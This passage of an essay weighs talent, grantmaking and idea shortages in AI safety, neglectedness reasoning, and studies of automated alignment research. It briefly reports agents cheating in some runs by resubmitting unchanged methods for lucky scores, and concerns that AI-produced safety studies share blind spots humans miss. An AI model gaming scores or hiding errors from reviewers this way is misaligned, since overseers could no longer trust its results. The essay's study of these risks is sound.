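Research managers, who oversee other people's projects, are also hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good one need not be a great researcher. The field can therefore recruit some managers from people whose own research is unremarkable, and perhaps from managers in other industries. But few programmes look for such people. Most select for research skill and tend to produce more people who want to be researchers.

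### The shortage of grantmakers

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats Julian Hazell's estimate that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that a new recruit at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The dollar figures overstate the job's value because, by the post's own account, the money would usually go unspent for another year without the recruit. The recruit gets it spent sooner, and perhaps on better things.

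Besides naming organisations that could use more money, Scott Alexander challenged this claim by pointing to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its temporary grantmakers spend a month or two looking into applicants and then move millions of dollars on fairly simple grounds. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, the Fund ought to stop. The post's author answered that the Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient Giving's new staff would spend much of their time deciding what the field lacks and then finding someone to found it. This work takes far longer per dollar, and Coefficient Giving had already closed one of its open calls to make time for it. The answer explains why founding projects needs more staff, but not why temporary grantmakers couldn't handle the ordinary applications in the meantime.

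Alexander also wondered why the many bright young people who want grantmaking jobs couldn't do them. Hazell had earlier told him that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. The post's author disagreed, and named four people who had joined his team during or soon after their studies and had moved large sums within 18 months. He said the difficulty was that these recruits needed experienced managers, who were also scarce. Hazell then clarified that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior either. So funders have much the same problem as the research organisations they fund.

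The hiring round itself became part of the dispute. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications. It later told unsuccessful candidates that it had received more than 1,500, according to an email that one of them posted under the advertisement. The organisation often hires fewer people than it planned because it won't appoint anyone below its standard. One angry commenter argued that an employer who finds a qualified person and still leaves the job empty is not short of talent. This argument leaves out the harm a poor grantmaker can do by wasting a manager's time and a great deal of money. But Coefficient Giving's choice makes sense only if that harm would be greater than the harm of leaving millions of dollars unspent for a year, and the organisation did not try to show that it would be.

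Another commenter asked when a funder should hire more grantmakers. If it has plenty of money and strong applicants, extra staff can get through the queue. But Coefficient Giving seemed to have plenty of money and too few strong applicants. In that case, the field needs more founders and researchers, and some grantmakers might do more good by leaving to start something themselves. More grantmakers would help only if they could bring good projects into existence. The commenter expected this to be very hard and wanted evidence before believing otherwise.

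Coefficient Giving says it has had strong success so far, much of it with founders from outside its usual networks. A new grantmaker adds to the number of people working on AI safety if most of its founders come from outside the field, but if they come from existing safety organisations, part of the gain is at those organisations' expense. The same worry applies to hiring grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a governance grantmaker's view that a senior person who moves into grantmaking usually gives up a great deal of valuable work, possibly more than the move is worth. This is one reason funders often prefer to hire someone young and wait for them to learn.

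## The argument that ideas and judgement are scarcer, and what automated research changes

Some people in the field think that most projects on the lists of undone work are minor, that nobody knows how to align an AI system far more capable than its makers, and that researchers don't even agree on how to approach the problem. On this view, new recruits therefore join existing lines of work, and the field produces more papers without getting much closer to a solution. AI safety would then be limited by ideas, however many newcomers it trains. Several writers defend parts of this argument, but the full version given here is a reconstruction.

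### The case that more people add papers but little progress

John Wentworth, who had reported in 2023 that alignment was short of money, gives the fullest version of this argument. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He explains the pattern with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months trying to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. He produces some toy results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Funders can see that Bob has results but can hardly measure whether they matter, so over time the field fills with people like Bob.

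This could happen without anyone being dishonest. But as Wentworth points out, it would also happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and refers readers who doubt this to other posts. One is by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects an AI system's capabilities to improve suddenly and many of the properties keeping it aligned to then break. He reviews a range of research proposals and argues that they leave this problem neglected. Someone who doubts that such a jump will happen has much less reason to call the existing work minor.

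A later reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible, since people should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also repeated a commenter's point that most work in many fields is poor, and that a few people do good work anyway. Another critic drew a comparison with language research, where older specialists insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and so weren't progress towards real understanding. The networks later overtook the specialists' own methods. This is a good warning against dismissing a whole field's work, although language researchers could compare methods using performance scores, and alignment researchers have no measure as reliable.

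One participant in a forum discussion opposed rapid growth because of this same lack of a score. The proposal was to expand the alignment field from roughly 150 people to 10,000. The participant argued that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people to it rather than thousands of people, and that start-ups can at least measure success in money. Without such a measure, the participant argued, a large field would probably chase whatever was easy to count, as psychologists had done with statistical significance. The participant also thought that the field had gained many research groups but almost no new research agendas in five years, because newcomers need mentors and a community, and communities reward conformity.

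The proposer answered that the 10,000 could work in hundreds of small organisations, and that more people would make more attempts, with a better chance that one attempt was right. The proposer also suspected that people who had become pessimistic about alignment now found every new agenda unpromising. The two could not settle this by counting new agendas, because they disagreed about what deserves to be called one.

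Another forum writer complained that people in the field weren't even trying to think of ways to spend very large sums. The writer accepted that talent is scarce and suggested that the standard for useful work may be so high that the field should spend far more on finding and training people who can meet it. The suggestions included a lifelong income for alignment researchers, an entire school system and, more cheaply, an office to check and formalise other people's results. A funder could adopt nearly all of them without thinking much about alignment itself, which the writer presented as an advantage. The post is therefore mainly about capacity and offers little support for the claim that technical ideas are scarce.

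### A shortage of ideas or of experienced people

Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He thinks that researchers with about the skill of a physics postdoc can often see how to start on the hard problems, while the science undergraduates whom the field usually recruits cannot. If he is right, the field needs more working time from a rare kind of person, which is a shortage of capacity. Ideas would be the limit in a stronger sense if such people already had plenty of time and still found nothing.

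*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives some evidence for the stronger sense. David Africa, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had not yet found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas. For example, researchers talk about a language model's "persona", but it isn't clear whether they should define it as a state the model tends to return to, a hidden variable behind its answers, or a cluster in its internal activity. An established team can be stuck on such a question while it has people free to run experiments. Yet Africa also wants the field to invest heavily in researchers with good judgement, because they turn vague worries into precise questions. So he too expects the ideas to come from experienced people's time.

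Others say that the field lacks people who understand the problem. One forum writer who holds this view argued that few people acquire the skills and attitudes needed to make sense of the problem because feedback is poor, and that good funding and management are hard to build because progress is hard to evaluate. Another participant replied that better teaching would help but would use up the time of the few who already understand. The participant suggested paying newcomers to study the whole problem, since a funder can check whether someone has learned a curriculum much more easily than whether their research is any good.

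In 2021 one of the field's best-known theorists gave an answer that is consistent with both sides. He expected alignment to resemble other research areas in the long run, with room for many people and a few who contribute far more than the rest. But he thought it was hard to grow the field quickly, and much harder without a good idea of what researchers should be trying to do. While mentors remained so scarce, he guessed that the standard for joining would be roughly that of a tenure-track post at a top university. People who could find their own direction might do valuable work without a mentor, though he thought fewer people would enjoy working that way. He described these views as off the cuff, and he was talking only about theoretical work.

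His answer suggests why the two shortages are hard to tell apart. A junior researcher with a precise question can work for weeks on her own, but one with a vague question has to go back to her supervisor every few days. A lack of clear questions therefore uses up supervisors' time and looks like a lack of supervisors. In turn, supervisors who spend the week answering juniors have little time to think of better questions. To separate the two shortages, someone could relieve a group of senior researchers of their other duties for a year and see whether they produced new approaches that other experts found promising.

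### The saying that ideas are cheap

The researcher who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which another organisation then developed and published, disputes the view, common among researchers and start-up founders, that ideas are plentiful and matter less than carrying them out. If that view were right, the field could hardly be short of ideas. He has seen people who repeat it guard their own ideas for fear that someone else will publish first. He thinks they confuse an idea's value with what its originator can get for it. Anyone who hears an idea can use it or claim to have had it already, and most of the credit goes to whoever does the work. Someone who gives away a good idea therefore helps other people and gets little in return.

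If he is right, researchers probably keep secret some ideas they will never have time to pursue. The field would then have more ideas than are visible, and part of its apparent shortage would come from how it gives credit. But researchers can be just as afraid of being beaten to a trivial paper, so secrecy doesn't show that the hidden ideas are important. His experience with the statement also partly supports the saying. He thought someone with marketing or political campaign experience should work out the strategy, so his idea was valuable but still needed other people's capacity.

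He advises doing just enough work to show that a project is real, then inviting others to join in return for authorship. This worked for many of his papers in graduate school. A friend of his sends a plan to a few dozen colleagues, and this has mostly attracted interest rather than theft. The risk of theft is greater for junior researchers, and he has heard of well-resourced teams that openly threatened to take a junior researcher's idea.

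### Two tests of automated research

AI agents can now do some research themselves, which gives a rough test of what remains scarce when labour is plentiful. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They tested agents on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They later retitled the study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a narrower and more accurate claim.

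For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score. It could also see what the other four had tried. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

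gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A geometric mean multiplies the numbers before taking a root, so a method that brought no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and checked the leading methods on another test that the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that test.

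For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They offered 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour for each agent, excluding hardware. One researcher working all eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

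The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

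Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Every run began with a survey of published research, which gave the agents plenty of human ideas, so the result doesn't show that such ideas are no longer worth much. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single trial, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. For these failures, the literature apparently already held enough ideas, and the field had lacked the labour to test and tune them. This is good evidence for the capacity-limit argument, at least for problems with a reliable score.

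The outcome was very different when Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues had used. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 in model fees, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if for the conference.

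The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The graders still gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had reasonable initial hypotheses and more labour than they used, but they judged poorly which hypothesis deserved a better experiment and when to start again. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak experiments and wrote papers about negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders found later, and the agents mostly responded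 by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They reran the question about tables with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar faults, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or its set-up. They plan to repeat the study on more papers and with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the agents may well do better.

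### Where the limit moves when labour is cheap

The made-up field from earlier has 500 ideas but only 100 mentors, who can supervise one project each. If agents replace the juniors at no cost, the field still runs 100 projects, because it already had enough juniors. If agents need so little guidance that a mentor can oversee ten projects, there is enough supervision for 1,000 projects but only 500 ideas, so ideas become the limit. If agents need more checking than juniors did, the field runs fewer than 100 projects.

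Much therefore depends on how hard it is to check the agents' work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a model's safety, or which research to do next, is fuzzy. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain after training will tend to be ones people miss.

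They also worry about how people combine the results. Suppose ten studies find a model safe, and each had a 10% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is one in ten billion. If one AI system produced all ten studies and they share a single blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10%. A developer that treated their errors as independent in that case would be far too confident, even with an honest statement of uncertainty in each study.

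This argument is about future systems, and the two experiments give it only limited support. The graders who worked with Kirgis and colleagues easily saw what was wrong. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. But Kirgis's graders had spent months on the same questions, and such careful grading takes days. Few safety results get a reader like that, and anyone qualified is probably one of the senior people the field is already short of.

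One way to save their time is to first automate research where experiments or formal proofs can catch mistakes, then use what it produces to help with the rest. Even then, people have to choose what to measure. In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for such a small effort, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on the same audit that produced the score, so any failure the audit doesn't cover would not have shown up.

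Automation has already changed what employers want from people. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers get more out of AI agents than beginners do, because they notice bad design and correct it. Beginners often accept whatever the agent produces, and somebody has to rewrite it later. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard people must meet to be useful.

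In the 2024 edition of this research, yams, Jones and colleagues found that three of the four kinds of organisation they listed had the greatest demand for "Iterators", who run experiments on an existing agenda. Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations in the later interviews expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years.

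Africa expected faster change, predicting in March 2026 that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He advised against hiring or funding people mainly to do that work. He thought AI might roughly double the speed at which people turn vague concerns into precise questions, but would not replace their judgement within 18 months. He admitted that the evidence on this was thin, and that machines might achieve good research taste by searching through enough possibilities. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed are consistent with his forecast, but he was one of their two graders and works at the same institute as Bowkis, so these sources partly share a point of view.

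Nobody has measured how much of AI safety research is specified well enough for agents to do it reliably. If most of it is, many projects on the lists of undone work could soon take a few thousand dollars and a few days of a senior person's attention. If only a small part is, agents will mostly produce more of the kind of papers Wentworth thinks the field already has too many of. In either case, the field will need more people with good judgement. Many have so far developed it by running experiments as juniors, so employers who hand those experiments to agents will need another way to train junior researchers.

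## What it shows about a task that nobody is doing it

A researcher who finds a promising task that nobody has taken on may have noticed something everyone else missed, or others may have seen it and had good reason to leave it alone. Many people assume the second, reasoning that if the task were any good, someone would already be doing it.

### The reasoning from efficient markets

When many well-informed people are looking for profit, they buy any underpriced share they spot, and their buying pushes up the price until it is no longer a bargain. An outsider who thinks she has found a bargain is therefore probably missing something.

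In 2013, GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* applied this idea to philanthropy. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had expected donors to chase good stories and leave many excellent projects unfunded. Several years of searching made it less confident. It had thought that no major foundation worked on meta-research, the study of how well research itself works, and that the area was promising. When it looked closer, it found several major funders with an interest. Even asteroid detection, which sounds too far-fetched for most donors, was receiving tens of millions of dollars. GiveWell still believed that some causes were badly underfunded, but it no longer thought there was an easy way to identify them.

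*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the inference into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the value of one more researcher on a task is

marginal value = (k + u) / r

where r is the number of people already on the task, k is how good it looks to you, and u is the part of its value that you can't see. Suppose that tasks A and B both look worth 10, and that ten people work on A and five on B. If those people chose at random, you have no reason to expect a hidden difference, and one more researcher adds 1 unit to A or 2 to B. If they are well informed and share your aims, they would have moved between the tasks until another researcher added the same to each. B must then have a hidden flaw that makes it worth only half as much as A, and its smaller crowd is no reason to join it.

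The formula fails for a task nobody is doing, since dividing by zero gives an infinite marginal value. The first person may achieve little. *A cause can be too neglected*, an essay about overlooked animal welfare problems such as the treatment of baitfish, points out that whoever starts has to build the knowledge from scratch and probably found an organisation staffed entirely by beginners.

An AI theorist who has written at length about this kind of inference thinks it holds only where someone who sees an opportunity can act on it and keep the reward. An underpriced house would quickly find a buyer, for example. But if houses in a town are overpriced, a sceptic can refuse to buy one but has no practical way to bet against a particular house, so prices can stay too high for years.

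His example from research is a simplified world in which every project needs an academic and a grantmaker. The academics take on any project that earns them two citations per day of work, and the grantmakers fund any project that brings them enough prestige. A cheap project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige stays undone, though nobody thinks it worthless. If the academics alone had the wrong incentives, one altruistic researcher could apply for the money and do the project. When the grantmakers have the wrong incentives too, she can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a researcher. So a person can notice a very valuable task and still be unable to do it.

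He had better luck treating his wife's winter depression, which standard light boxes had not cured. He searched for anyone who had tried far more light, found nothing, and put up about 130 bright bulbs in their flat, which seems to have mostly worked. One patient with no comparison proves little about medicine, but he could pay for the bulbs himself and needed nobody's approval, which made it much more plausible that he had found something the medical system had left undone. He also warns that it is very easy to invent a story about why a system is broken.

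### Whether research works like a market

A researcher in language processing has argued that most problems that are both important and solvable have already been solved. When Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers rushed to apply it to every important problem in the field, and by mid-2019 they had finished the straightforward ones. His rule of thumb is to be suspicious of an obvious idea if the tools for it have existed for three years or more.

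A statistician disagreed, using examples from his own career. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods, in the early 1950s. Bayesian statisticians could have used these methods immediately but didn't until around 1990. An engineer published an excellent class of error-correcting codes in 1963, but textbook writers kept describing such performance as out of reach until the statistician and a colleague returned to the codes in 1996. He blamed the incentives, since researchers get easy rewards for small additions to existing work and few for reading widely.

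These cases show that a good idea can wait for decades, but they don't show how often this happens. People remember them because the ideas worked, and nobody records the ideas that researchers were right to ignore. The first researcher conceded that his rule fits incremental work better than breakthroughs. He expected that if a typical paper at his field's main conferences had not been written, someone else would have published something very similar within a year or two.

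AI safety probably falls somewhere in between. Many people in the field want to reduce the danger, so they have a motive to take up a valuable task even if it earns them little credit. But the field is small and depends on a few funders, so there may be few people who could notice a particular task and get it paid for.

### Five reasons for leaving a task undone

*Neglectedness is not enough*, another forum essay, argues that neglect counts in a task's favour only if its cause is unrelated to how important or solvable the task is. Neglect has at least five possible causes.

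One possible reason nobody is doing a task is that nobody has thought of it, in which case the task may be as good as it looks. The statistician believes this happened with the simulation methods, because hardly anyone knew both what the physicists could do and what the Bayesians needed.

People may also have had no time to consider the task. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, made this point about his own team in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a recruitment post from late 2025. If readers wished the team were doing something, he wrote, there was a good chance that it lacked the capacity to think much about the area, or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. The team had three people investigating grants and expected to give away more than $140 million that year. It had tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants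 in a year, and it thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had previously been passing over mainly weak projects, the extra grants should have been worse. This is only mild support, because the team was assessing its own grants in a post meant to attract applicants. A colleague added that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas less well. A funder may therefore be neglecting a subject only because it hasn't hired enough people who can assess it.

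In other cases nobody does the work because nobody would fund or reward it, which may be true of the study of chatbot interfaces that Brundage found missing. That lack of support isn't evidence that the study is worthless, but a researcher who wants to run it will face the same obstacle.

The value of a task may also be hard to show to potential supporters. Finally, people may have looked at the task and judged it useless or harmful. Only this last reason counts strongly against the task, and even then the judgement may be mistaken or out of date. If several people declined because they foresaw harm, going ahead may be an instance of the unilateralist's curse.

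Finding the reason a task is neglected by elimination works only if every plausible reason is considered, and an outsider can easily leave one out. *Neglectedness is not enough* uses elimination on forecasting and international cooperation. It argues that existing academic disciplines would promptly reward progress on either, so the problems are probably neglected because they are intractable. But the essay itself suggests another possible reason. People can respectably spend a career failing to solve a famous problem, but it is much harder to do that with one nobody has heard of.

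### Problems that are hard to recognise

In November 2025, Wei Dai, who has spent years trying to explain neglected AI risks, published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow an AI system's release while it looked unsolved. A chatbot that helps people build biological weapons is one example. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow the release anyway. Dai was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but he soon published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the possibility of influencing universes vastly larger than our own, which shows why he expected that reaction.

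He thinks researchers and funders are also more likely to miss problems that leaders can't recognise, and so to neglect them. If he is right, we can infer little about such a problem's importance from its neglect.

Dai also draws a more controversial conclusion, that work on very legible problems could do little good or even harm. If leaders hold back a system until the legible problems seem solved, solving one of them brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. In Dai's view, making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

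Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold anything back. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered a similar objection by limiting the argument to problems that really would delay a release. The narrower argument is still valid, but it applies to few problems if few would delay a release. Another critic thought that the best time to work on a danger is just before AI systems become capable of it, when researchers can demonstrate it in experiments. By then the problem is usually legible too. Dai had assumed that legible and illegible problems were equally tractable when comparing them, and this critic argued that they usually aren't. A third commenter was more sympathetic but worried that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The main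 example was training models on people's ratings of their answers.

One sceptic wanted to see lists of neglected problems but suspected that many were neglected for good reason. Dai offered a list of philosophical problems and a comment from a philosopher who thought them important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. The sceptic replied that most of them could wait until people had built a highly capable AI, provided that it let people correct it. Dai took the lack of interest as a sign that the problems were illegible, while the sceptic had considered them and decided against working on them now. A newcomer who knew only that nobody was working on the problems could not have told these two explanations apart.

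Illegibility is also a convenient excuse for bad work. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell who was doing worthwhile work on illegible problems and who was wasting their time. If a problem's value is hard to show, its neglect is weak evidence that it isn't worth working on, but a researcher still needs some positive reason to think it is.

Dai was astonished that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument in two or three decades. One commenter replied that there are far more possible lines of thought than people to follow them, so finding an easy idea can be harder than working out a difficult one. Another thought that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had given the core of the argument, in different words, in a 2023 talk.

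### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a task is good, and that 20 people, including her potential funders, could have started it. Anyone who examines it takes it up with probability 30% if it is good and 5% if it is bad. If each person has a probability e of having examined it, and they act independently, then

chance that it is undone if good = (1 − 0.30e)^20

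chance that it is undone if bad = (1 − 0.05e)^20

Bayes' rule weights these by the starting chances of 60% and 40%:

chance that it is good, given that it is undone = 0.6 × (undone if good) / [0.6 × (undone if good) + 0.4 × (undone if bad)]

| Case | Undone if good | Undone if bad | Chance it is good, given that it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has a 2% chance of examining it | 89% | 98% | 58% |
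| Each person has a 50% chance of examining it | 4% | 60% | 9% |
| As above, but a lack of funding makes take-up ten times less likely | 74% | 95% | 54% |

When people are too busy to look, finding the task undone hardly changes her opinion, because there is about a two in three chance that none of the 20 has examined it. When each person has an even chance of having looked, about ten of them have probably passed it up, and she should be very doubtful. In the last row, just as many people look but most couldn't get paid to do the work, so she can infer much less about the task from their inaction.

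A field limited by capacity is closer to the first row, and one where able people are looking for projects is closer to the second. AI safety has parts of both kinds. If a task needs a senior researcher or a grantmaker's attention, its neglect is weak evidence against it, because those people are busy. If a junior researcher could do it in a month and get a paper out of it, its neglect is stronger evidence, because many juniors are looking for such projects. Neglect should also become stronger evidence where AI agents can easily test an idea against a reliable score.

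The example assumes that people judge the task independently. If one person looks and the other 19 rely on that person's judgment, the chance that the task is good falls only from 60% to 52.5%. If everyone reasons that someone would already have done a good task, nobody looks, and they learn nothing from its neglect.

### Finding out which reason applies

Before asking why nobody is doing a task, a researcher should check that this is true. Somebody may have done it under another name, as Shlegeris perhaps had with Dai's argument, or a company may have done it without publishing. GiveWell found no substitute for the work of finding out who is active in an area.

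Then she can ask the people most likely to have considered the task. Under the assumptions of the example, the chance that it is good falls to 52.5% if one person examined it and turned it down, to 25% if five did, and to 7% if ten did. So the number of people who examined it matters a great deal, and few will have published anything about a project they decided against. She should also ask why they didn't pursue it. If they ran out of time or couldn't find a grant, that gives her little reason to doubt the task. A specific flaw is more worrying, but she can often check whether it is real and whether it still applies. For example, a method that was hopeless in 2022 because no model was capable enough might work now.

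A funder can tell a researcher whether it has rejected proposals for the task or never received one. People who publish lists of undone projects could help by recording why they think each one is undone. Rethink Priorities' team admitted it had not explicitly considered the reasons.

She can also examine the task herself. *Against neglectedness* argues that neglect is much weaker evidence about a problem than even a shallow look at it. A 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Cause prioritization* page calls neglect just a heuristic for tractability, perhaps useful for scanning thousands of possible areas. A researcher with one task in mind doesn't need to do that, and she will probably learn more from spending a week trying to do the task than from the fact that nobody else has.

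The reason nobody is doing the task should also affect what she does. If people were merely busy, she can start work. If nobody would pay for it, she needs to find a funder first. If nobody can see why the task matters, a clear explanation or a small demonstration may be more useful at first than the research itself.

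## When an unassigned task is worth more than the top priority

A researcher may look into a task, conclude that it is good and that nobody is doing it, and still be wrong to take it on, because she would have to stop doing something else. The switch makes sense only if a year on the task is worth more than a year on her top priority.

None of the researchers and funders discussed here has published a figure for how good a task must be before someone should leave the top priority for it. The rule below is a reconstruction from points they make separately. She should switch if

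task's value × chance that nobody else does it × fit − switching cost − expected harm > what she adds at the top priority

The task's value is what a well-suited person would add by working on it for a year, and the researcher's fit is the share of that value she could add herself. Switching cost is mostly the time she would lose while learning a new subject and finding a salary. Expected harm is the damage the work might do, multiplied by its probability. The *threshold* is the task value at which the two sides are equal.

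Replaceability matters for a researcher's current job as well as for the new task. If someone equally good would take over her job, she gives up less by leaving it. A researcher who discounts the new task because others might do it, but counts everything she does in her current job as her own contribution, will stay in that job too often.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are made up. Suppose that n people working on a problem for a year produce

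V × ln(1 + n)

where V is a measure of the problem's importance and ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, each doubling of a large workforce adds about the same amount, so the hundredth person adds far less than the first. One forum commenter recommended similar reasoning for alignment, with a fixed percentage reduction in risk for each doubling of the total effort.

The researcher's top priority has V = 100, and 49 other people work on it. The unassigned task has V = 10.

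| Her options | Value of her year |
|---|---|
| Join the 49 others at the top priority: 100 × ln(51/50) | 1.98 |
| Start the task alone: 10 × ln(2) | 6.93 |
| ...with a 70% chance that nobody else does it | 4.85 |
| ...and half the fit | 2.43 |
| ...and a quarter of a year lost in switching | 1.93 |

The last step is to subtract what she would have added at the top priority in those three months, which is a quarter of 1.98. So the task is slightly worse than her current work, even before she allows for any harm, though it first looked three and a half times as good.

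The average value of work on the top priority is the wrong figure to use in this comparison. The 50 people produce 393 units, or 7.9 each, which is more than the task is worth even in the second row, so anyone who used the average would never leave. A spreadsheet on the value of AI safety careers contained this error. It divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field, and the author added a correction after a reader pointed out the mistake.

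Every input is a guess, so the gap between 1.93 and 1.98 is far too small to show which option is worth more. If she needed eleven weeks to switch instead of thirteen, the task would be worth more. It would also be worth more if she stayed for two years, by 4.36 to 3.96, because she would lose the switching time only once.

The 70% figure also assumes that her work is worthless if someone else does the task. That is true of drafting a single letter, but not of a research problem with room for two, where a second person would still add 10 × ln(3/2), or 4.05. Counting this at half fit raises the task's value from 1.93 to 2.54, so she should take it. She therefore needs to ask whether another person would finish the task or only start it.

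The threshold depends most of all on how crowded the top priority is. With the other inputs unchanged:

| Others at the top priority | What she adds there | Task value (V) needed to justify leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.53 | 49 |
| 19 | 4.88 | 25 |
| 49 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 199 | 0.50 | 2.6 |

If a researcher would be the tenth person working on the most important problem, a task nobody is doing has to be about half as important to be worth taking instead. That threshold falls below 3% if she would be the two-hundredth.

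### Why a shortage of people cuts both ways

A shortage of people raises the value of her current work as well as the chance that the task stays undone. Suppose a shortage leaves only 19 others working on the top priority and raises the chance that nobody else does the task from 70% to 95%. The task is then worth 2.07 to her after the switching cost, while her current work is worth 4.88. She should stay, even though the task will probably never be done. Now suppose that people are plentiful, with 199 others working on the top priority and only a 30% chance that nobody else does the task. The task is worth 0.92 and her current work 0.50, so she should leave. With other numbers, a shortage could favour leaving, but it doesn't always. When people are plentiful, she has more reason to suspect that others have looked at the task and found a flaw.

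A shortage also leaves many tasks undone at once, so a task that a researcher happens to notice has to beat the other undone tasks as well as her current work. One person looking for useful things to do in 2025 wrote down 130 ideas, ranked them, and kept 12. Many of the rest had looked fine when first written down but poor on inspection. The same person also talked to 20 researchers at a conference that year, and half of them called their own lack of time their biggest bottleneck. Researchers like these could truthfully describe several tasks as good and undone, and still be right to decline most of them.

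### When a problem needs several people at once

The first person on a problem may achieve almost nothing in reality, although the logarithm makes that person the most valuable. One interpretability researcher expects each newcomer to a research area to add more than the last at first and less only later, because it is very hard to do research entirely alone.

If a task produces nothing until three people are working on it, a lone researcher adds nothing, however neglected the task is. If two people are already working on it, she adds the whole result by joining them, 10 × ln(4) or 13.9, which is seven times what she adds at the top priority. For tasks like this, she would do better to look for ones that two people have started than ones that nobody has.

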